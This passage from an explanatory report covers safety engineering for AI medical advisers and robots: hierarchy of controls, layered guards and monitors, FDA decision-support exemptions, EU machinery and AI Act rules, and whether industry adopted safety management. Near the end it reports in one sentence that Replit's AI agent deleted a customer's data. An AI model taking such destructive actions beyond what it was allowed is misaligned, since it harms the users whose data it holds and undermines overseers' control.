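| Remove the hazard | The adviser does not handle injections into the spinal fluid at all | Doctors get no help with those injections |
| Replace it with something safer | Doctors choose from the protocol's doses instead of typing a number | They may choose the wrong line |
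| Add a physical or technical barrier | The pharmacy machine has a maximum dose | Smaller overdoses get through |
| Rely on procedures | A nurse compares each order with the protocol | A busy nurse may skip it |

A monitor like AgentSpec's is a technical barrier, so developers should first consider whether they can remove the hazard.

Most systems need several layers of protection, because each can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple, thoroughly verified guards around components that nobody can verify, and further safeguards in case the guards fail. However, they warn developers not to assume that layers fail independently. For example, if the adviser and the nurse both use the copied weight, the nurse will confirm the overdose.

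None of the company or national AI safety frameworks they examined mentioned guards or layered defence in this sense. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, and they compare this approach to a fox guarding a henhouse. They found an exception in a research proposal called "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier. But they think even this proposal gives too little attention to hazard analysis and to whether the specification covers every hazard.

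### When an adviser counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. Under a 2016 law, decision support is exempt if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and guidelines.
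- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace it.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the method, the data and the supporting studies in plain language. The software should also point out missing information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions does not meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA's examples show where the line falls:

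| Software | Device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs and provides the studies behind the ranking | No | The doctor can review the basis |
| Ranks treatments for depression without the full studies | Yes | The doctor cannot review the basis |
| Warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Yes | The decision is urgent |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes to use | Yes | The user is not a professional |

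Warnings about drug interactions are also exempt if the doctor can review their basis. Software that gives one specific instruction is normally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a small correction to a version issued on 6 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment, and calls this unusual for changes of this size. The head of the FDA said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

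Fox and Thomson would place software that ranks chemotherapy drugs at level 1, because a bad recommendation could kill somebody. Under the American criteria, the same software can be exempt. The exemption makes sense if doctors review the basis for the software's recommendations, but studies of automation bias show that even trained doctors often accept wrong advice. Pointing out missing information also has limits, because software can report that a patient has no list of medicines but not that an existing list lacks warfarin. The exemption is therefore weak evidence that an adviser is safe, and a careful developer would still write a safety case.

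European rules have had a similar gap. McInerney, Scott and Johnson (2021), in *Are Regulations Safe?*, describe their own tool for British family doctors, which calculated a patient's risk of six cancers and suggested a referral if a score was above 5%. Under the EU rules at the time, it belonged to the lowest class of device, so its makers could certify it themselves, even though a low score could wrongly reassure a doctor and delay a diagnosis. McInerney and colleagues argue that the rules favoured known hazards and treated unknown ones as harmless. They also argue that one-off approval does not suit software that its makers keep improving.

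In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comments on a different approach it is considering for devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper rates risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting with full autonomy, and the other measures the harm if somebody relies on a wrong output. Fox and Thomson's levels have no scale for autonomy, so their chemotherapy adviser would stay at level 1 even if the hospital let it order drugs by itself. The FDA's paper also suggests testing these devices somewhat as doctors are tested, first on knowledge and safe behaviour and then under realistic clinical conditions. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to anything.

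People still disagree about who should be held responsible for mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best able to evaluate the devices, which fits Fox and Thomson's view that suppliers have a duty of care. Doctors can judge individual recommendations, but only the developer can examine how the system performs across thousands of them.

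### The rules for a robot

A robot's manufacturer cannot avoid regulation on the grounds that a professional reviews each movement. The main law in the European Union is the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace an older directive in January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks and then reduce them in an order much like the hierarchy of controls: design out hazards where possible, add protection against those that remain, and warn users about any risks still left. An outside body must assess machines that have some types of safety functions based on machine learning.

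The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, gives more detailed requirements. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot itself and another for the complete installation, including the tool and the workplace. This division matters because a harmless arm becomes dangerous when somebody attaches a blade. The new edition also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work close to people, including limits on force and pressure. It does not cover robots for healthcare or the home, so the developer of the rehabilitation centre's robot would need other standards.

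The EU's AI Act of 2024 was going to impose extra requirements, such as those for data and cybersecurity, on AI that performs safety functions in machinery. In June 2026, the EU adopted amendments that remove machinery from those direct requirements. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that machinery now needs to meet only its own sector's safety rules, which should give equivalent protection. The amendments also narrow the term "safety component", so that a feature that only assists users is not automatically high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody.

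Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this equivalent protection does not exist yet. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. In the article's hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker and the forklift does not brake. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, because the forklift kept no record. Fox and Thomson's audit records would help find the fault, and a manufacturer can add them without waiting for a law.

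Other high-risk systems also have more time. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

### Was Fox right about industry?

In his 2014 interview with MIRI, Fox said that active safety management had not been adopted widely enough in commercial products, and called this a serious concern. He thought companies had little reason to look for problems, because proving that an AI system is safe, like proving that a drug is safe, is expensive and may reveal that it does not work very well. He expected AI to need regulation much like that of the drug industry.

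Practice has improved since then. Penda's clinics use a tool that intervenes when it detects a possible danger, Doctronic's system passes difficult cases to physicians, and Google DeepMind tests its robot models for safety and recommends several layers of protection. Researchers have also built many monitors for language-model agents, though most of the evidence for these monitors comes from experiments.

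Other evidence still supports Fox. Replit announced the separation of development and live databases after its agent had deleted a customer's data, although the hazard was easy to foresee. At Veterans Affairs, nothing links a rule in use to the reason for it, so it would be hard to assemble a safety case from those rules. Bloomfield and Rushby report that AI developers now know about safety cases but often apply them with too little scepticism. Regulation in this field has also not caught up with regulation of the drug industry, and in 2026 both the FDA and the EU relaxed or postponed some of their requirements. Fox's judgement is now too harsh about monitoring, but it still seems largely right about hazard analysis and written safety cases.
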